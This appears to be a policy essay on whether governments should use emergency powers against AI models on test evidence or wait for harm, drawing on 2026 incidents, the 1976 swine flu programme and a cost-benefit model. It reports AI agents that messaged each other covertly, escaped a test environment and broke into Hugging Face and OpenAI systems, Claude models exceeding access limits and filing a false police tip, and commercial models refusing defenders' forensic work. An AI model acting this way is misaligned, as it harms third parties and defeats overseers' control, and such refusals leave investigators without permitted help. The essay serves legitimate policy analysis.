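The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that this rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

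The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out passages but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

This review raises problems for both sides. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, that reassurance weakens as models improve, and METR estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. But being unable to rule out misalignment is not evidence of capability, and a government that accepted it as a trigger could declare an emergency over almost any frontier model.

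METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, even with this access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

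If that threshold had been the legal trigger for an emergency, the company and its best-informed outside reviewer could have disagreed about whether the emergency had begun. The public would have heard of the disagreement nearly four months later, with most of the key evidence blacked out.

### The classified assessment under Executive Order 14409

The US government is also creating its own test. In Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up the voluntary testing scheme, President Trump told the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials will also use the process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The National Security Agency leads the work, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy regards as a marked shift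 from public safety standards to national security assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that agencies are to consider defensive as well as offensive uses. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

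Critics of Trump's AI executive order object mainly to its secrecy. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, without public rulemaking. Developers can discuss with the government whether a model is covered, but officials will share the results with them only "as appropriate". A company could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold was or which result had put the model over it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's individual cybersecurity measures, but criticizes its lack of transparency and accountability.

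There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. Neither reason applies to the definition of a dangerous capability, the method for setting the threshold or the test's record of errors. If officials published those, outsiders could at least judge whether the test was a sound basis for emergency action. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the government would have to learn about the biological results that worried Amodei in some other way.

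## What is lost by waiting for a serious incident?

If tests can mislead in both directions, a government may prefer to wait until a model has done serious harm, when the evidence should be clearer. The case for acting earlier rests on three premises: AI capabilities grow faster than governments respond, the first serious harm may be very large or go unnoticed, and some harms cannot be undone. If all three are true, a government that waits will sometimes learn for certain what a model can do only when it is too late to prevent the damage.

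People could argue about these premises only in the abstract until July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI system had broken into several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company did not know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

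OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from 26 August, attributes most of the activity to agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, guessing that it might hold the answers. No human had told any of them to attack it. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part.

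An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, when agents exchanged messages and reached the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not know how significant these were. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The agents were online again by 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, because it uses AI to sort through its security alerts. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July. By then the agents had also spent six days attacking OpenAI's internal network and had gained full control of a research cluster.

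The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords and keys for internal services. They also used four accounts on four other companies' services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Its investigators also lost time. The commercial AI models they tried first could not tell a defender from a hacker and refused to analyse the attack, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model.

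This case falls between a near miss and a serious incident. Containment failed and another company suffered an intrusion, but nobody was hurt and most of the damage was repairable. Officials who had promised to act only after a serious incident could have spent weeks arguing over whether this was one.

Neither company's account mentions a government order to stop. OpenAI itself halted the tests and locked away the research model. In August, the federal scheme for reviewing new models was still voluntary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), and the government had not published its details. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the behaviour,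 and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent the company separate questions, and some lawmakers pressed for a "kill switch" bill.

### How far models improve during a delay

In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that rate, a delay of *t* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6). The table applies this formula to the Senate's investigation and to some longer delays common in lawmaking.

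| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure to Hawley's letter | 50 days | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure to Hawley's deadline for answers | 72 days | 1.6 times |
| An inquiry that takes six months | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| A bill that takes a year to pass | 12 months | 10 times |
| A full two-year Congress | 24 months | About 100 times |

METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months, less time than passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first deadline in Hawley's investigation. After a year they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A law drafted around today's models would probably apply to very different ones by the time it took effect.

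These figures are rough, especially the two-year row, which depends on a recent trend continuing for far longer than anyone can guarantee. A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Defenders also benefit from better models. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which would normally have taken days.

Governments sometimes act quickly. In June the Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline about a day after a cabinet member heard of the problem. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI capabilities do advance faster than investigations and ordinary legislation, but officials who already have a suitable legal power can act much faster than models improve. In July they may not have had one. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic restricted who could use a model, and a similar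 letter might not have stopped OpenAI from running tests on its own computers. The speed of AI progress is therefore a strong reason to create emergency powers in advance. It is a weaker reason to use them before any harm occurs, because an official who already has the power could wait for an attack and respond the same day.

### Would the first serious harm be large, and would anyone notice?

Waiting for an attack works only if the first one is survivable and someone sees it.

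None of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 was a catastrophe. But the damage at Hugging Face was limited partly by the agents' goal. OpenAI concluded that they were fixated on finding test answers, and they gained far more control over other people's computers than that required. A criminal or a hostile state with the same abilities could have tried to destroy data or spread further. Hugging Face's defences also helped, since the company detected and stopped the intrusion, but nobody knows how well they would have worked against agents trying to cause destruction.

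Cyberattacks can be small or large, and a small one may well come before a large one. A contagious biological weapon could kill a few people and then disappear, but it could also spread widely from its first release. The laboratory trial with novices left open how much AI helps with biological weapons work, and break-ins at software companies, however many, would not answer that question.

There is much better evidence that harm can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were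 much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to say that it might have information about a killing. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam without ever reaching an investigator.

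The Philadelphia delay was not unusual. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August.

Someone who favours waiting could answer that people overlooked these events because they were trivial, and that a poisoned town would get noticed. A spam filter caught the false tip, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had opened individual patients' records in Australia. This argument is fair for violent or disruptive harm, but it works less well for stolen secrets or hidden access to a power grid, where an attacker has good reason to cause no visible trouble until later. Even an attack that is noticed may be hard to trace. Hugging Face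 had caught the intruders and recorded thousands of their actions, but it did not know whose model they were using until OpenAI came forward. A criminal group would not have done so, and a government that needed proof of which model was responsible before acting against it might have waited a long time.

### Which harms cannot be undone?

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of private data. During the incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. This mattered little because the data concerned an AI benchmark. Exposing medical records or the design of a weapon would matter more, and it would be just as impossible to undo. Published model weights also cannot be recalled once others have copied them.

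Irreversibility alone can't justify emergency measures, though. Every death is irreversible, and governments still allow cars, surgery and swimming pools, mostly regulating them through ordinary law. People who would act early are worried about harms that may be both irreversible and very large, or that may remove the means of responding. For example, if an AI system escaped human control and copied itself widely, an order to its developer might achieve nothing. The 2026 incidents show that models can get out of a test environment without permission. In each case people at the companies could still stop the runs, so the incidents don't establish that a lasting escape is likely.

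The case for acting early is therefore strongest where a first attack could be huge or could put a model beyond anyone's control, and weakest for harms that arrive gradually and leave time to respond.

### Do small incidents teach enough?

The main reply is that small failures come before a catastrophe and do much less harm, and that people learn from them and reform follows. On this view, governments don't have to choose between acting on a test result and waiting for a disaster. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

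Considerable evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three previously unknown break-ins. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests after a Claude model went beyond its instructions. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It calculated that if this monitoring had been on during the July tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the incident in asking governments to make security standards compulsory.

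OpenAI's new rules were soon tested. Under them, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

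OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said that work would resume only after it had checked its fixes and completed further tests. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks and which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". By November, the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

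OpenAI's response had improved. It took about eight weeks, from late May to 19 July, to get from the first sightings to a proper response, whereas in September it got an alert in minutes. But the September escape came less than a month after the company published its lessons from July, and a basic part of the new protection did not work. Small incidents helped OpenAI fix the weaknesses they exposed, but it learned little from them about the next weakness.

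Governments have done less. By early autumn the Hugging Face break-in had led to letters from senators, proposals for a shutdown law and, on 29 September, a White House meeting with AI executives. Companies made nearly all of the practical changes, and they could reverse them under competitive pressure. It may be too soon to judge, since reform after an accident often takes years, but that delay is what worries people who would act early.

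This reply is also hard to use as a defence of waiting, because small incidents prevent large ones only if someone treats them as a reason to act. A government that ignores near misses because they did little harm gets no benefit from them. So anyone who relies on warning shots has good reason to accept some strong measures after a near miss, which comes after a worrying test but before a serious incident.

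### When asking for proof becomes a way of delaying

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also object to waiting. They value evidence, but argue that regulators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some kinds of risk. Familiar harms that are simple to measure are easier to study than unprecedented ones, and AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to release. They also point to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence to play down the urgency of regulation and delay it.

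The 2026 incidents fit the argument about who holds the information. Philadelphia's police did not know they had received a false tip, so they could not have complained about it, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about the company's automated research. The comparison with tobacco is less exact. By the mid-1960s smokers were already dying and scientists had strong evidence of why, so the tobacco companies were disputing harm that had happened. An AI catastrophe has not happened, and a person can ask in good faith for proof that AI could cause one. AI companies are also not all behaving like tobacco companies. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

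The fact that some people have a motive to delay does not prove that the danger is real. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with rules that produce evidence, rather than act without it. They set out 15 goals for doing this, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules would have helped most with the delays of July to October, when companies knew or could have found out about break-ins that the victims had missed. The rules cost far less than shutting down a model, so a politician who wants to see harm before declaring an emergency has little reason to oppose them.

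## What goes wrong when an emergency is declared before any harm?

An emergency order takes a product away from people, unlike rules that make companies report incidents and share test results. Some people want officials to wait for actual harm before issuing such an order or declaring an emergency. They worry that nobody can disprove a forecast of harm in time, and that officials can use the forecast as a pretext. They also worry that emergency powers outlast their cause, and that a false alarm makes the public less likely to believe the next warning.

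Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, warned in October that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred (Frazier 2026, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*). This is partly a worry about precedent, since even a justified emergency order could make it easier to issue an unjustified one later.

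### Forecasts that nobody can refute in time

Suppose the government had kept Heron off the market in March because of the test on the replica waterworks, and no real waterworks had been harmed by Christmas. Officials could say they had prevented an attack, and the company could say nobody would have attacked, but neither could prove it. Officials who issue such an order therefore run little risk of being shown wrong, so they have less reason to be careful.

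Cyber policy writer Sean Lawson sees a related problem in how people talk about AI disasters. In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on banking, the internet or utilities, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people worry about it. He thinks cyber policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years. That history is a good reason to ask what evidence supports a forecast besides the forecaster's seniority, though it doesn't show that the latest warning is wrong, since earlier attackers did not have these models.

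The objection is much weaker against a test result. Although nobody can check whether an attack would have come that year, another team can rerun the waterworks test and may find that Heron succeeds in two attempts out of ten, not seven.

### Pretext and persistence

A claim of danger that is hard to refute is also a convenient excuse for using emergency powers. Trump declared his border emergency expressly to get around Congress, as Goitein observes, but anyone could examine the facts about the border, whereas an AI declaration might rest on a classified test that the public couldn't check. In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned, in a line Diamond quotes, that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, worries that "cybersecurity" can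 become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Courts may look for a pretext, but often only after an order has taken effect.

Governments also tend to keep emergency powers long after the threat has disappeared, according to a legal scholar writing for Balkinization (2023). She analysed case studies that the International Commission of Jurists had prepared in the early 1980s, and found that governments usually introduce these powers over weeks, months or even years. An emergency based on capability evidence could be especially hard to end, because the threat would not pass as it does when a flood recedes or an attacker is caught. A model that can take over a waterworks this year will still be able to do so next year, and its successor will probably be better at it.

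### The swine flu programme of 1976

The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 is an unusually well-documented false alarm. In January and February, a new influenza virus infected about 200 young soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One or two died, but the disease was otherwise mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the scientist who then headed the national institute for infectious diseases. Experts were alarmed mainly because they thought the virus descended directly from the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic, the worst influenza on record. They inferred this because survivors of that pandemic carried antibodies to the same type of virus.

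David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, heard from nearly all his advisers that a pandemic was less likely than not. He refused to estimate the probability, and in March he sent his superiors a memorandum that gave them two weeks to decide. One scientist later described the reasoning as a grid with four boxes: a pandemic or none, a vaccination programme or none. The grid left out harm from the vaccine, so public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came without a programme.

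President Gerald Ford announced that month that the government would try to vaccinate everyone in the country before December, and Congress provided $135 million. Arguments over children's doses and liability for injuries delayed the first injections until 1 October. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early surveillance had suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes death, was about seven times as common among the vaccinated. Later reviewers put the risk of death from the syndrome as a side effect at about one in two million, which implies roughly 20 deaths. No pandemic came, and nobody isolated the virus outside Fort Dix.

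Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they ruled out party politics and concluded that Ford had wanted to protect the public. They blamed specialists who were overconfident in theories based on little evidence, health officials who were determined to make their political superiors do the right thing, and a premature commitment to deciding more than was necessary.

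Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed a quick answer to have vaccine ready by the autumn, but the government could decide later whether to vaccinate the whole population. In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argued that officials could have started production at once and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They thought that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake".

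They also asked, as one of Sencer's advisers had at the time, what evidence would make officials change course, and to what. Nobody had answered the adviser. Ford had announced the programme without conditions, so when the summer passed with no new outbreak, he had no agreed reason to reconsider. Congress's auditors similarly recommended that the health department set fixed points for re-evaluation whenever it has to act on very limited scientific data.

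The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had pressed for immediate vaccination and opposed stockpiling. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* he defended that position as based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. The case for stockpiling depends on how fast health workers could have delivered the vaccine after a second outbreak. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if they had supplies, but nobody tested this.

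The evidence on public trust is less clear than the case's reputation suggests. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco. A television reporter told the two scholars that the Center for Disease Control had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. In AI, the testing bodies would face a similar risk. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation supplied the evidence for an emergency and the harm never occurred, officials might ignore its next finding, even if that finding was correct.

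The comparison with AI has limits. Neustadt and Fineberg believed that no test could predict how deadly a new influenza would be, so officials could learn that a strain was as dangerous as the one in 1918 only after people somewhere had died. AI testers can measure some dangerous abilities before release, although they cannot tell whether anyone will use them. Suspending a model also does not expose 40 million healthy people to a physical risk. And the swine flu case doesn't clearly support waiting for harm, because a soldier had already died when Sencer wrote his memorandum, so a rule that required some harm would have let the programme go ahead. The better lesson is to prepare while deciding whether to act. After Heron's March test, officials could have helped waterworks repair the flaw and drafted an order against the model while they decided whether to issue it.

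### Earlier alarms about technology

OpenAI raised an early alarm about AI in February 2019, when it announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students had released their own replica. People never used GPT-2 to produce propaganda on the scale OpenAI had feared, and critics accused the company of having sought publicity.

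GPT-2 is weak evidence against government action, because OpenAI itself chose to delay the release and the delay did little harm. The US government went much further when it tried to restrict encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed that software makers build in access for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

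The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan retell the encryption story in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a narrower law against people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have sometimes kept new powers over a technology, as the United States did after a wave of terrorism with dynamite. Their examples show that early restrictions can be too broad, though people remember false alarms more easily than restrictions that worked.

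### Resilience and ordinary law

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor proposed resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They warned that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

The 2026 essay is more specific about what counts as drastic, listing three features that make a measure more extraordinary: it rests on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and officials bypass the normal process of government to impose it. On this view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be. The Fable 5 order had the first two and much of the third, since the Commerce Department used an existing statute but skipped public rulemaking.

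Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical argument is that restricting models relies on a single point of control, while resilience spreads the defence across many. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep extending its restrictions, perhaps to open-weight models and to researchers' movements between countries. To build resilience against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people to report software flaws and using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and little would be wasted if the forecast were wrong.

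But resilience takes time to build, and the organizations that need it most are often badly prepared. Frazier gives some examples in another essay, *The End of the AI Binary* (May 2026). Private owners hold roughly 50 to 85 percent of America's critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and many run old systems they can no longer update. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2025 that even the Navy had made "minimal progress" in reducing its cyber weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments are bad at building resilience, which needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. They also concede that limiting access to a model might help in the short run.

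Their argument also deals mainly with people who misuse AI, but at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked without being told to. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the theory behind resilience more broadly, including the claims that AI progress faces strict speed limits and that people can control advanced systems without first giving them the right aims. If those claims are wrong, defenders may not have enough time to adapt. Resilience is therefore a strong reason against a long ban based on one test, but a weaker one against a short delay that lets waterworks repair a known flaw.

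Frazier accepts the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos and an OpenAI model as good evidence that unskilled attackers could carry out extensive cyberattacks, and says the public does not need immediate access to tools that powerful. But he objects to the legal route, because Congress did not write the Defense Production Act or the existing emergency laws to let a president vet models before release. He wants Congress to pass a new law instead, with expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

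### Can safeguards make emergency powers acceptable?

Some legal scholars reply that abuse should be addressed by setting better conditions on emergency powers. Under the usual legal standard, an emergency measure must follow a severe crisis, be transparent and temporary, avoid discrimination, and be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, argue that governments may occasionally use an emergency to change public policy permanently. For such measures, they replace necessity and proportionality with two tests: broad agreement across political parties and institutions, and a stricter check for harm to vulnerable groups. George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because leaders of both parties supported it, while Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's student loan forgiveness fail.

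Schmidt and Kimbrell answered Chachko and Linos in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, written for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group that campaigns to limit emergency powers. They argued that a crisis produces a false consensus, because frightened citizens rally behind their leaders and opponents fear looking disloyal, and that the policy then outlasts the mood that justified it. They also thought Chachko and Linos's test was too flexible, since the Senate had voted down a rescue of the car makers before Bush went ahead with one. Chachko and Linos replied in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their check for vulnerable groups guards against consensus caused by fear, and that they would keep time limits and active review by courts.

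The critics have the stronger argument about consensus. A check for discrimination would catch a panic that singled out a minority, but not one that led both parties to support a pointless restriction on everybody. Time limits help more. The Heritage Foundation proposes a two-year limit on emergencies declared by a president, and the proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end a declaration after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

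Chachko and Linos offer less support for acting on capability evidence than their title suggests. Their first condition, even for the ambitious measures they defend, is a severe crisis, and Heron's March test would not qualify as one. A permanent AI licensing system created by declaration after that test would therefore fail this condition. They would judge a temporary order against one model by the usual standard of necessity and proportionality, which also requires a crisis.

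### Which objections would remain after real harm?

Waiting for harm would not solve the problem of lasting emergency powers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and launched an era of executive power that has only expanded since, the legal scholar Michael McConnell writes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*. Waiting also would not stop presidents from using an emergency as a pretext. Covid-19 was a real disaster, but Biden relied on it to forgive student debts, a policy that Chachko and Linos say nobody can persuasively call strictly necessary to deal with the pandemic. After an AI attack, a president could use a real injury to punish a company that had little to do with it. These are reasons to limit all emergency powers, whatever triggers them. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start limiting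 them now.

Two other objections apply specifically to acting on capability evidence. A test result can lead officials to respond to a danger that does not exist, whereas after a real attack they may blame the wrong model or exaggerate the damage but cannot be wrong that something happened. An emergency measure based on a test result also has no natural end. Officials could reduce both problems by answering in advance the question that Sencer's adviser asked in 1976. For example, an order against Heron in March could lapse after 30 days unless an independent team had reproduced the attack, and end earlier if the waterworks repaired the flaw.

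## How can a false alarm be weighed against a late response?

An order that lapses after 30 days limits the damage from a false alarm, but officials still have to decide whether to issue it, and waiting also does harm if the threat is real. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of choice for about a century, because a council must decide whether to grit the roads before it knows whether they will freeze. Their method shows which facts the answer depends on, though it can't settle the argument about AI.

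### The break-even probability

Acting early is cheaper on average than waiting once the threat is likely enough. Officials who always act early pay for the measure even when the threat is not real, while those who always wait usually pay nothing but occasionally suffer a large loss. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* says that someone who can buy full protection at cost *C* against a loss *L* should do so when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. Richardson cites studies that put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for drying raisins, so a raisin grower should act on even a 4% chance of rain.

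Early action against an AI model might prevent only part of the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of the measure, and *L* the loss if the threat is real and the government waits for harm. Let *r* be the share of that loss which only early action would prevent. Waiting then costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting early costs *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Acting early is cheaper when *p* is higher than

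*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

which matches Richardson's more general rule of dividing the cost by the part of the loss that action can prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order against Heron would cost $1 billion, an attack using Heron would cost $100 billion, and acting early would prevent half of that loss while acting late would prevent none. The threshold chance of an attack is then 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. If the chance is 5%, waiting costs $5 billion on average and acting early costs $3.5 billion. If it is 1%, waiting costs $1 billion and acting early costs $1.5 billion. The table varies each number in turn.

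| Case | *C* | *L* | *r* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 2% |
| Cheaper measure | $0.1 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| More disruptive measure | $10 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 20% |
| Smaller attack | $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.5 | 20% |
| Larger attack | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Early action prevents most of the loss | $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.9 | 1.1% |
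| A late response works nearly as well | $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.05 | 20% |

People arguing about AI emergencies discuss *p* and *L* much more than *r*, which depends on how well a late response would work. If officials can cut off a model within an hour, waiting is safer against a cyberattack that unfolds over days. Cutting off the model does little about a contagious virus that someone has already released. *r* also falls when a model spreads beyond its developer's control. By May, an order against Heron would prevent so little that the threshold may have risen faster than the probability.

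### What a positive test is worth

Officials can't simply read *p* off a test, because tests make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These are the average results for 20 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Not dangerous | 1.9 | 17.1 | 19 |
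| Total | 2.7 | 17.3 | 20 |

About 30% of flagged models (0.8 out of 2.7) are dangerous. The rest are false alarms, even though the test correctly clears nine out of ten harmless models, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the figure would drop to about 7%. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged a model, the probability that the model is dangerous could rise from 30% to 77%, provided that the two tests did not share the same flaws.

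The 30% figure is the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, so it can't be compared directly with the 2% threshold in the Heron example, which applies to the chance of an attack. For an attack to happen, someone must also get access to the model, want to do damage and find a poorly defended target. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten would lead to the $100 billion loss. Then the chance of an attack is about 3% for a flagged model, 0.5% for an untested one and 0.1% for one that passed, so only the flagged model is over the threshold. Across 20 models, acting on every flag would cost $2.7 billion and prevent $4 billion in losses on average, whereas restricting all 20 would cost $20 billion and prevent $5 billion. A policy that produces more than twice as many false alarms as true ones can therefore be worthwhile. But if only one dangerous model in 20 led to an attack, acting on every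 flag would cost more than it saved.

The test in this example is useful because it flags dangerous models eight times as often as harmless ones. An alarming result that testers could get from almost any model is weak evidence of danger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that if a testing method succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, it provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. Anthropic objected to Amazon's finding on similar grounds.

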